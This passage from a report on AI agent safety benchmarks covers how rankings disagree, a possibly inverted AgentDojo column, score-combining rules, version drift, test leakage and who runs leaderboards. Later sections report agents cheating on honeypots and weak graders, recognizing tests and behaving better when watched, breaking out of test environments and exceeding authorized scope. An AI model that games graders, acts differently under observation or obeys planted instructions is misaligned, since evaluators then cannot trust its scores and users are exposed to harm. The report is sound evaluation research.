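| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
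| Minimax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Model rankings change sharply from one benchmark to another. Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 is the safest on ODCV-Bench but ties for last on AgentDojo. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues calculated a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94). They concluded that the rankings are essentially unrelated, which is consistent with the four benchmarks measuring independent kinds of safety.

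### What Kendall's W measures

Kendall's W measures how far several rankings agree. Suppose $m$ benchmarks each rank $n$ models. Let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. If the benchmarks agree, some models collect low sums and others high ones. If they disagree, the sums bunch together. W compares the actual spread with the largest possible:

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)-m\sum_g(t_g^3-t_g)}$$

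The last term corrects for ties, where $t_g$ is the number of models in group $g$, a set of models tied on one benchmark. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same sum of ranks.

Unrelated rankings don't give a W of 0. Without ties, W depends on the average correlation $\bar r$ between pairs of rankings:

$$W=\frac{1+(m-1)\bar r}{m}$$

When the rankings from four benchmarks are uncorrelated, W averages 0.25. A value of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2, so these rankings disagreed slightly more than random ones usually would.

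The p-value of 0.94 means that random rankings would agree at least this much 94% of the time. It doesn't show that the four kinds of safety are independent. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. Noise also lowers W. Even two AgentHarm rankings of the same models, each based on a different set of 50 tasks, might not agree closely.

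InjecAgent contributes very little. Ten of the 11 models score zero, and Grok comes last because one of 50 attacks succeeded. The interval for a score of zero out of 50 extends to 7%, so this difference could be chance. The test effectively compares three rankings, with a little extra evidence against Grok from InjecAgent.

The published scores also don't reproduce the published W. With the correction for ties, they give a W of 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.67. This W is still below the chance average, so the corrected figure alone wouldn't change the conclusion.

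### The AgentDojo column may be backwards

As an earlier section noted, the AgentDojo column may be inverted, showing the percentage of attacks that failed. The main reason to suspect this is that three models score 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. The two benchmarks use different attacks and tasks, but a gap of 100 points is hard to explain that way.

The answer depends on AgentDojo's "security" score, which Li and colleagues subtracted from one. Sources differ on whether a higher score means that attacks succeed or fail. Invariant Labs, which helped develop AgentDojo, describes the security measure as whether an attacker can achieve their goal. Li and colleagues ran the Inspect version of AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. The documentation for that version gives the opposite definition, then labels the same measure "targeted attack success rate". In *AgentThreatBench*,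 another benchmark in the Inspect Evals collection, security means resisting the attack.

Li and colleagues argue that the 100% scores are genuine because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. In AgentDojo's first tests in 2024, more capable models also tended to be easier to hijack. Li and colleagues add that the models come in nearly the same order in four of the environments, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. But this consistency doesn't show whether the column is inverted, because an inversion would affect every environment, and reversing two rankings together leaves their correlation unchanged.

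Reversing the column would create other conflicts. Llama 4 Maverick, the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent at 42%, would be hijacked in only 8% of AgentDojo cases, while Grok 4.20 would be hijacked in 60% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 2% on InjecAgent. The evidence favors an inverted column, mainly because reversing it would remove the three largest conflicts, but it isn't conclusive. A reader could settle the question by finding the run log for a banking case in which the agent sent the attacker money and checking whether the scorer recorded security as 1 or 0.

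The direction matters a great deal for the conclusion, as W calculated from the published table shows.

| Scores used | W | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| As published, 11 models | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| AgentDojo reversed, 11 models | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| As published, without Grok 4.20 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| AgentDojo reversed, without Grok 4.20 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

If the column is backwards, the four benchmarks agree more than chance would predict. Much of that agreement comes from Grok, which would then be last on all four. The other ten models would show some agreement, but not enough to rule out chance. The strongest correlation between any two benchmarks would also change sign. As published, models that do well on AgentDojo tend to do badly on ODCV-Bench (rank correlation −0.53). Reversing the column makes the correlation +0.53. Neither value is significant after correcting for the six pairs tested.

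Based on the average of the four published scores, Qwen 3.5 Plus ranks first among the 11 models, with an average unsafe rate of 22.5%. Reversing the AgentDojo scores puts Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 4.5%, and moves Qwen to ninth. Before combining scores, a tester should use at least one run with a known outcome to confirm whether a higher score in each column means safer or less safe.

### Rules that pick different winners

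Even with correct scores, the winner can depend on how the tester combines them. In the invented results below, higher is better on every test.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses fraud requests | 98% | 99% | 88% |
| Avoids accidents | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Resists planted instructions | 62% | 40% | 80% |
| Completes harmless work | 96% | 97% | 83% |
| **Average** | **88.3%** | 83.5% | 84.0% |
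| **Sum of ranks (lower is better)** | 8 | **6** | 10 |
| **Worst score** | 62% | 40% | **80%** |

Agent A has the best average, B has the best ranks and C has the best worst score.

An average counts a point on every test equally. A's excellent refusals therefore make up for its obeying 38% of planted instructions, even though a criminal only needs the planted instructions to work. The company could give the planted-instruction test more weight. If the other three tests share the remaining weight equally, C overtakes A once that test counts for more than about 39% of the total.

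The choice of tests also sets weights, even if nobody intends it. Two of Li and colleagues' four benchmarks cover prompt injection, so a plain average would give injection half the weight. The mix of requests also affects the average, as on Arena's board, because scores can differ widely between categories. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the average score was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

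Some testers rescale scores so that every benchmark has the same spread. This stops a benchmark with widely varying scores from dominating the average, but it can magnify noise. On InjecAgent, for example, the single successful attack on Grok would put that model about three standard deviations from the average of the 11 models.

Ranks avoid the problem of different scales by ignoring the size of each gap. B wins in the example because it is one point better than A on three tests, while its 22-point deficit on planted instructions puts it only one place behind A. Adding other agents can also change the result, even if A's and B's own scores stay the same. If three weak agents join the board and score 50% on everything, B drops from third to sixth on planted instructions, its sum rises to 9, and A takes first place with 8.

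Ranking agents by their worst score keeps high scores elsewhere from hiding a serious weakness, but it lets the hardest benchmark determine the ranking. VeriHarm-Bench, for example, includes only tasks on which an earlier agent did harm. If it were one of the benchmarks, it might supply every agent's worst score, and the others would have no effect.

A harmonic mean is a compromise between the average and the worst score. HiveTrace uses one to rank guardrails, filters that check messages for harmful content. Its score combines the share of safe content a filter lets through with the share of harmful content it catches, and the lower of the two counts more. With a harmonic mean, A's lead over C in the example shrinks from 4.3 points to about 1.

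Minimum scores often suit a buyer better. The company sets a minimum score for each harm, rejects any agent that falls below one, and chooses the remaining agent that completes the most work. With a minimum of 60% on every test, A and C pass, and A wins because it completes more work. With a minimum of 75%, only C passes. The company should set the minimums before it sees the results, or it may set them to suit an agent it already likes.

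Checking whether an agent meets a threshold also requires enough runs. Suppose the company will accept an attack success rate of at most 5%. An agent that withstands all 50 attacks in a test hasn't shown that it meets this limit, because its interval reaches 7%. It would have to withstand about 73 attacks without a failure to lower the top of the interval to 5%.

None of these rules can fix measures that are misleading on their own. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer service agents in which a safety check blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Averaging the 94% with other scores would make these agents look good. Any combined score should include the safe completion rate.

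### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced a composite score called the Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). The index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model still refuses when a user tries common techniques for getting around refusals.

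The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same kind. It then combines the two rates in a mean that gives more weight to refusals, because the harms are severe. If $R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests and $C$ the compliance rate on harmless ones, an arithmetic mean of this kind is

$$S=wR+(1-w)C,\qquad w>0.5$$

The exact value of $w$ can determine the order, as older results from one of the component tests show. *FORTRESS* (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a risk score of 14.09 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, and gave o1 scores of 21.69 and 5.2, respectively. Subtracting each score from 100 and combining each model's two results with the formula gives the following.

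| Weight on avoiding risk | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 82.1 | 86.6 |
| Two thirds | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Three quarters | 84.0 | 82.4 |

The top-ranked model changes at a weight of about 69%, so two indexes that both favor refusals could still rank different models as safer. Scale AI, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, ranks models by risk alone and prints the over-refusal score in parentheses. This shows the trade-off, but a model that refuses too much can still rank first.

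An arithmetic mean can also rank a useless model above a useful one. Suppose refusing harmful requests makes up three quarters of the score and answering harmless ones makes up the rest. A model that refuses everything then scores 75, while one that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 72.5.

The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends on context. It has listed malicious tool calls for future versions. The index currently measures how models answer requests, so it gives the invoice company some evidence about dishonest employees but almost none about planted instructions or accidents.

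The test conditions also differ between models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety filters. This makes sense for judging misuse, because a criminal could run an open-weight model the same way. But a company that puts its own filter in front of an open-weight model might get a safer system than the index suggests.

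### One number or a profile

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defends a single score for capability, calling the company's index a more useful synthesis than any other metric while warning that it may not apply to every use. A single score has practical advantages for safety too. A buyer can choose only one agent and has to weigh the risks somehow, and a published formula lets others criticize the weights. It also makes it harder for developers to advertise only their best results.

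The argument is stronger if the averaged scores tend to rise together, because the average then loses little information. Given the doubt about the AgentDojo column, it is unclear whether agent safety scores tend to rise together.

Qi and colleagues argued in March 2026 against any single score that ignores how people will use the agent. They proposed a profile of five properties and tested it on 13 systems with 100 scenarios.

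| Property | What it means | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The agent completes legitimate work and doesn't refuse it | 26 |
| Robustness | It withstands planted instructions and faulty data | 20 |
| Safety | It stays within its permissions and confirms risky actions | 22 |
| Social-ethical alignment | It resists manipulation and requests to discriminate | 18 |
| Operational integrity | It copes with tool failures and tight budgets | 14 |

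They also argue that the scenarios should represent the agent's real work. Let $m(a,s)$ be the list of agent $a$'s five scores in scenario $s$, and let $P$ describe how often each scenario occurs in actual use. The profile a buyer wants is the average over that distribution:

$$T(a)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[m(a,s)]$$

A benchmark's mix of scenarios differs from what an agent meets in deployment, and it often includes too few rare but harmful events. To correct for this, a tester can weight each scenario by how common it is in deployment and how much harm a failure would do.

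Models with similar overall scores can fail in different areas. Qi and colleagues also calculated a risk-weighted failure rate, which weights each failed scenario by its severity. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly the same rate, 0.407 and 0.418. But Llama passed all 20 robustness scenarios and only 14% of the safety scenarios, while GPT-OSS passed 60% of the robustness scenarios and 36% of the safety ones. The invoice company, whose agent reads strangers' documents, would have reason to prefer Llama's profile if it could restrict the agent's permissions.

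A profile can still produce a short list without weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on all five properties and better on at least one. Removing the dominated systems from the published scores eliminates 11 of the 13 and leaves GLM-5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Robustness | Safety | Social-ethical alignment | Other two properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 90% | 68% | 83% | 100% |
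| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 55% | 61% | 100% |

A buyer choosing between them has to set weights. Qi and colleagues accept this when the buyer's priorities are known. With equal weights on safety and social-ethical alignment, Llama ranks higher only if robustness counts about 3.6 times as much as either one.

Small samples are a bigger problem for a profile than for a single score, because each property is tested on only some of the scenarios. Llama's advantage in robustness comes from two scenarios out of 20. The confidence intervals are 84% to 100% for Llama and 70% to 97% for GLM-5, so the trade-off between them may not be real.

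The study is also better evidence for reporting properties separately than for representative sampling. Qi and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves and ran them with five simulated tools and invented data. They suggest using records from real deployments as a next step. Without such records, nobody knows how close the 100 scenarios are to $P$.

Separate scores help a developer decide what to fix. Qi and colleagues added two defenses to all 13 systems, a warning around data returned by tools and a block on risky actions. GPT-OSS-120B's failure rate fell from 0.481, the third worst, to zero, tied for the best. Qwen3-32B's fell only from 0.462 to 0.443. Most of its failures came from users asking directly for confidential data or biased decisions, which the warning around tool data wasn't designed to stop. A ranking of these systems without defenses would have poorly predicted their ranking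 with them.

### A common set of benchmarks

Li and colleagues propose that researchers agree on eight to ten benchmarks covering all the main risks and run every model on them. Hubs could then compare agents without piecing together results from different tests, and readers could follow progress over time.

The survey has ten risk categories, so a small common set would have room for about one benchmark in each. The conflict between AgentDojo and InjecAgent shows the danger of relying on a single benchmark for a category. Robustness has no dedicated benchmark to include. The set would also need regular changes as models reach the top scores.

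The right number of benchmarks depends on how similarly they rank agents. A few could replace the rest if the rankings are similar, but if they are unrelated, leaving out any benchmark loses information the others don't provide. Settling the direction of the AgentDojo scores would therefore help in designing the set, though 11 models are too few to base the design on.

Li and colleagues also want the developers of each benchmark to report how closely its scores follow general capability. A test that mostly measures capability would add little to a safety ranking. They recommend comparing agents that complete about the same amount of harmless work.

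Running three agents 180 times on each of ten benchmarks would take 5,400 runs and cost about $10,000 at HAL's average of $1.84 per run. A company could afford that, but the cost would be high for a hub with many agents.

### Showing how firm a ranking is

A numbered list makes every difference between models look real, so some testers use broad grades instead. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades chat models against a reference group of existing models and warns that the results have substantial uncertainty. A good grade means that a model's risk is similar to or lower than the reference group's for the hazards tested, not that the model is free of risk. Grades avoid false precision among models in the same band, but two nearly identical models can still receive different grades.

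A hub can also show how often the order would change if it repeated the test. To do this, it samples tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking. It repeats this a thousand times and reports how often each agent came first. Each sampled task should include all its runs, because runs of the same task aren't independent.

Suppose the invented scores in the table are the agents' true rates, and the company repeats each test with 100 independent runs. Agent A would have the best average about 96% of the time. Agent B would have the best sum of ranks only about 40% of the time, because its first place depends on three one-point leads. Agent A's first place is much less likely to be due to chance, but the agent still obeys 38% of planted instructions.

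## Keeping a comparison valid over time

Six months after ranking its three agents, the invoice company may want to compare them with a new one. The old scores are useful for this only if the models and tests haven't changed. Even then, an agent that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use.

### Models that change behind the same name

HAL's developers found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and that resellers may supply different versions under one name. Other changes are public but easy to miss. OpenAI launched two cheaper models in September 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*) and had updated both by October 7 without renaming them (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). A prompt injection score for "GPT-6 Luna" could therefore belong to either version.

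A model's safeguards can change even if its weights don't. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one model with the same weights. With the outer safety filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards always refused. A database could list all of these results under the name "GPT-6.2 Astra".

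Changing a single setting can affect results as much as switching to a new model. Cisco found that the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was 45 points lower when Grok 4.1 Fast had reasoning switched on.

Changes to a provider's interface can also break an agent. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several agent harnesses after OpenAI removed an option that the harnesses used with two of its models. They warn that harnesses can fail without an error message, which in a safety test can make the agent look safer than it is.

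The first remedy is to use a dated endpoint, a model identifier that the provider promises to keep pointing at one version. The tester should also record which safety filters were on, because the provider may change them without changing the identifier.

The second remedy is a monthly reference run, in which the tester runs the same small set of tasks on the hosted agent and on an agent whose model weights the tester has stored. If only the hosted agent's score shifts, the provider has probably changed something. If both scores shift, the test software is the more likely cause.

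A small shift in a benchmark score doesn't prove that the underlying rate has changed. Suppose 12 of 200 planted instructions succeed in one month and 22 in the next. If the runs are independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

### New versions of a test

On December 2, 2026, Gray Swan added a result from its Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0 to the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Readers can tell from the version number that they shouldn't compare the result with one from an earlier version. The changelog entry for that day also lists chart updates, which wouldn't affect scores. A good changelog shows whether each change affects the tasks, attacks or scorer, or only the presentation.

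Readers may not notice that a test has changed if it has no version number. The original AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, had 629 security cases, while Stanford's database lists 1,081 items under the same name.

A version number shows readers that two scores aren't comparable. To compare the agents, the tester has to run the old ones again on the new version, as with new attacks from a contest. Suppose Agent A had an attack success rate of 10% on version 1, and a new Agent B has 18% on version 2. B looks less secure, but A's rate is 25% when the tester runs it on version 2, so B is more secure, at least against the newer attacks.

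The company should rerun every agent it might still choose. Adding 15 points to every other old score, because A's rate rose by that much, would be cheaper but could be inaccurate, since the new attacks may exploit a weakness that A has and other agents don't. If a provider has withdrawn a model, its old score can stay on the version 1 list but shouldn't appear in the version 2 ranking.

### Tests that leak or stop separating models

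Anyone can download AgentDojo's tasks, and its license allows reuse, so the tasks can end up in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect familiarity with the test. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws before and built a new version of the benchmark from flaws found in the previous three months.

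A perfect score is a problem even without a leak, because the test can no longer show which of two strong models is better. This is called saturation, and it can happen quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, came out in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the model used a custom OpenAI harness. It scored 62.7% in the default harness, so a test can be saturated for one agent and still be useful for another.

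Safety tests saturate when models' failure rates reach zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for a test of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If the next model also scores 0%, the test can't rank the two, but it is still worth running to detect a later model that does worse. InjecAgent already serves this purpose, having singled out Llama 4 Maverick.

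Keeping the tasks private, as Gray Swan does, makes leaks less likely but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Outsiders could spot the possible error in Li and colleagues' AgentDojo scores because that benchmark's code and documentation are public.

Private tasks can also leak to developers. A tester who runs them through a developer's online service sends the developer the text of every task, and reporting failures can reveal the test too. SecureBio's report led to a real improvement, but a perfect score on the same test afterward is weaker evidence than a good score on new requests of the same kind would be.

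Private tasks are usually better for a hub that people use to choose products, provided that someone outside the organization can inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. The operator can also publish old tasks when it replaces them, so that readers can check past scores. Researchers who want to know why a defense fails need public tasks, but should expect scores on them to become less useful over time.

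### BenchRisk: rating the benchmarks

The BenchRisk ratings in Stanford's database come from *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The team read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead its users, and 196 measures that reduce them.

Each failure mode has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, and BenchRisk initially assumes that the failure will happen. A benchmark earns points for each measure it has taken. If measure $j$ reduces the severity by a fraction $a_j$ and the likelihood by a fraction $b_j$, the points for that failure mode are

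$$s\Big[1-\prod_j(1-a_j)(1-b_j)\Big]$$

For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 0.7 and leaves the severity unchanged, so it is worth $0.8\times(1-0.3)=0.56$ points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points within each of five dimensions and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

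| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI, private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| ARC-AGI, public | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 |

Longevity, or how well a benchmark keeps its value over time, was the weakest dimension for most benchmarks, and 20 of the 26 scored 11 or less on it. The two versions of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that preceded ARC-AGI-3, show the effect of secrecy most clearly. Their scores differ by 43 points in longevity and by no more than seven in any other dimension.

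BenchRisk awards longevity points for secrecy itself, so its scores don't prove that private tests last longer. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, but they consider seven benchmarks far too few to draw a conclusion.

The ratings also depend on judgment. When five of the researchers separately assessed BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, a moderate level of agreement (kappa = 0.53). Three of the benchmarks, including the top-rated AILuminate, share at least one author with BenchRisk. In future, benchmark developers will be able to score themselves without providing evidence.

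BenchRisk's main limitation for comparing agents is that it leaves out failures specific to tests that use simulators, such as a badly calibrated simulator. Most agent benchmarks use simulated tools or environments. None of the agent safety benchmarks discussed so far, including AgentHarm and AgentDojo, is among the 26 it scores, but its list of failure modes is still a useful checklist for testers.

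### Three weaknesses of security benchmarks

A workshop at Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, dealt with agents more directly in April 2026. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) discusses benchmarks in which agents do security work, such as finding flaws in software. An agent that is good at this work may also be good at breaking into the benchmark. The paper describes three classes of weakness.

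**Benchmark vulnerabilities** let an agent get a high score without doing the task. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend stronger isolation and keeping the answers where the agent has no access rights. Because isolation can fail, they also suggest canaries, which are random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's output, the tester should discard the score. Testers can also pay for agents to try to cheat, to test whether cheating would cost more than a set budget, such as $10,000. If it would, and solving the tasks costs less, a high score is more likely to reflect skill.

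**Temporal staleness** means the tasks fall behind real threats. Researchers used intrusion detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although these were obsolete within two years. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping one stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a second set based on recent flaws. The invoice company could do this by keeping its 40 fixed instructions and adding a few new ones each quarter.

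Agents could write the new tasks faster than experts could. But an agent may write tasks that suit models like itself, so the paper recommends using several different models.

**Runtime uncertainty** comes from what happens during the run. In one hypothetical example, an agent writes a program to test some software, the test program itself crashes, and the benchmark counts the crash as a flaw the agent found in the software. An agent may also find part of the answer online. The remedies are to repeat runs, report the worst results as well as the average, and record the agent's file access, tool use and generated code from outside its environment.

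Abdelnabi and colleagues don't test these remedies. The case for the first is strong, since agents have already broken out of test environments. The value of the others probably depends on the benchmark. For instance, a canary can't detect an agent that changes the grader without reading the hidden value.

The paper also cites a case from BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information online. After processing about 30 million tokens, agents began to recognize that they were being tested and searched for the test's specification.

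### Agents that recognize a test

If an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, its safety score will make it look safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, while the two performed about equally on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), expects such tests to become more misleading over time and therefore interprets the similar scores as a sign of regression. That conclusion depends on how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior.

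In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models on a honeypot, a task that contains a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence doubled the newer model's lead from 23 percentage points to 46.

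On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. It seemed to peralice that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 and differs mainly in how it treats recognizable honeypots. If so, most of its threefold lead would disappear in real work.

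The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence experiment used a single environment. The added sentence may also have reminded the model to behave well, which isn't the same as the model recognizing a test by itself.

The effect on a ranking can be calculated. Let $q$ be the share of test runs in which an agent recognizes the test, $v_1$ its rate of unsafe behavior in those runs and $v_0$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

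$$v=q\,v_1+(1-q)\,v_0$$

Test awareness can distort a ranking when it affects some agents more than others. Suppose Agent X recognizes 90% of tests and is unsafe in 2% of those runs but 20% of the rest, which gives it a measured rate of 3.8%. Agent Y is unsafe in 10% of runs whether or not it recognizes the test. X ranks first, although it would do harm twice as often as Y in work that it didn't take for a test. If awareness affected every agent equally, the measured rates would all be too low, but the order would usually stay the same.

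More realistic tests can reduce the problem. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, GPT-5.2 recognized OpenAI's existing tests as tests 99.72% of the time. This share fell sharply when OpenAI built tests that recreate real use as closely as possible. The invoice company could use copies of past invoices instead of ones from "Example Supplier Ltd".

A tester can also run the same tasks with and without a sentence announcing the test, and publish both rates. Reading the agent's written reasoning helps too. In one example from OpenAI, a model considered which answer would earn the best grade. But a model can be aware of a test without writing it down, so a transcript that doesn't mention the test doesn't prove the model was unaware of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a change log added six days after publication, that finding no failures doesn't establish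 reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on awareness.

### Who runs the hub

The people who run a hub choose the tests, decide when to update them and settle disputed scores. Their ties to developers therefore matter, especially if the tasks are private.

| Operator | Possible interest | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Sells security products and works with developers whose models it tests | An independence policy, a changelog and a way to report errors, but not the tasks |
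| Princeton University, HAL | Some team members helped create benchmarks on the site | The code and the agent logs |
| ShellBench's developers | Several maintain one of the harnesses they compare | Exact versions, settings and some of the tasks |
| SecureBio, pre-release tests | Needs early access from the developer | A full technical report |

Gray Swan has the most commercial ties of the four, including its work with developers on the 13-model contest and with Nvidia on new benchmarks. On December 2, it added a prompt injection result for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL combined with Cygnet, a Gray Swan product. Gray Swan has an interest in how its own product performs, so a test of that product by someone else would be stronger evidence.

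These ties don't show that the scores are wrong. In Gray Swan's November contest, the Nemotron entry that didn't mention Cygnet was the easiest of 24 models to break, and Gray Swan published that result despite its work with Nvidia. Developers also have access and knowledge that outside testers need. SecureBio could test variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters off only because OpenAI provided them.

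An independence policy is most useful if it states who paid for the runs, whether developers saw the tasks or results early, and whether they could delay or remove a result. Such rights can vary between evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that it can't veto reports by METR's embedded staff but can require narrow redactions, and that its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether this approach will create meaningful oversight.

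A buyer can also test a hub's reliability by trying to reproduce a few of its public results. If the tasks are private, the buyer can write a dozen similar ones and check whether the leading agents rank in roughly the same order. This may expose a large error in the hub's ranking, but a dozen tasks are too few to confirm the order of agents with close scores.
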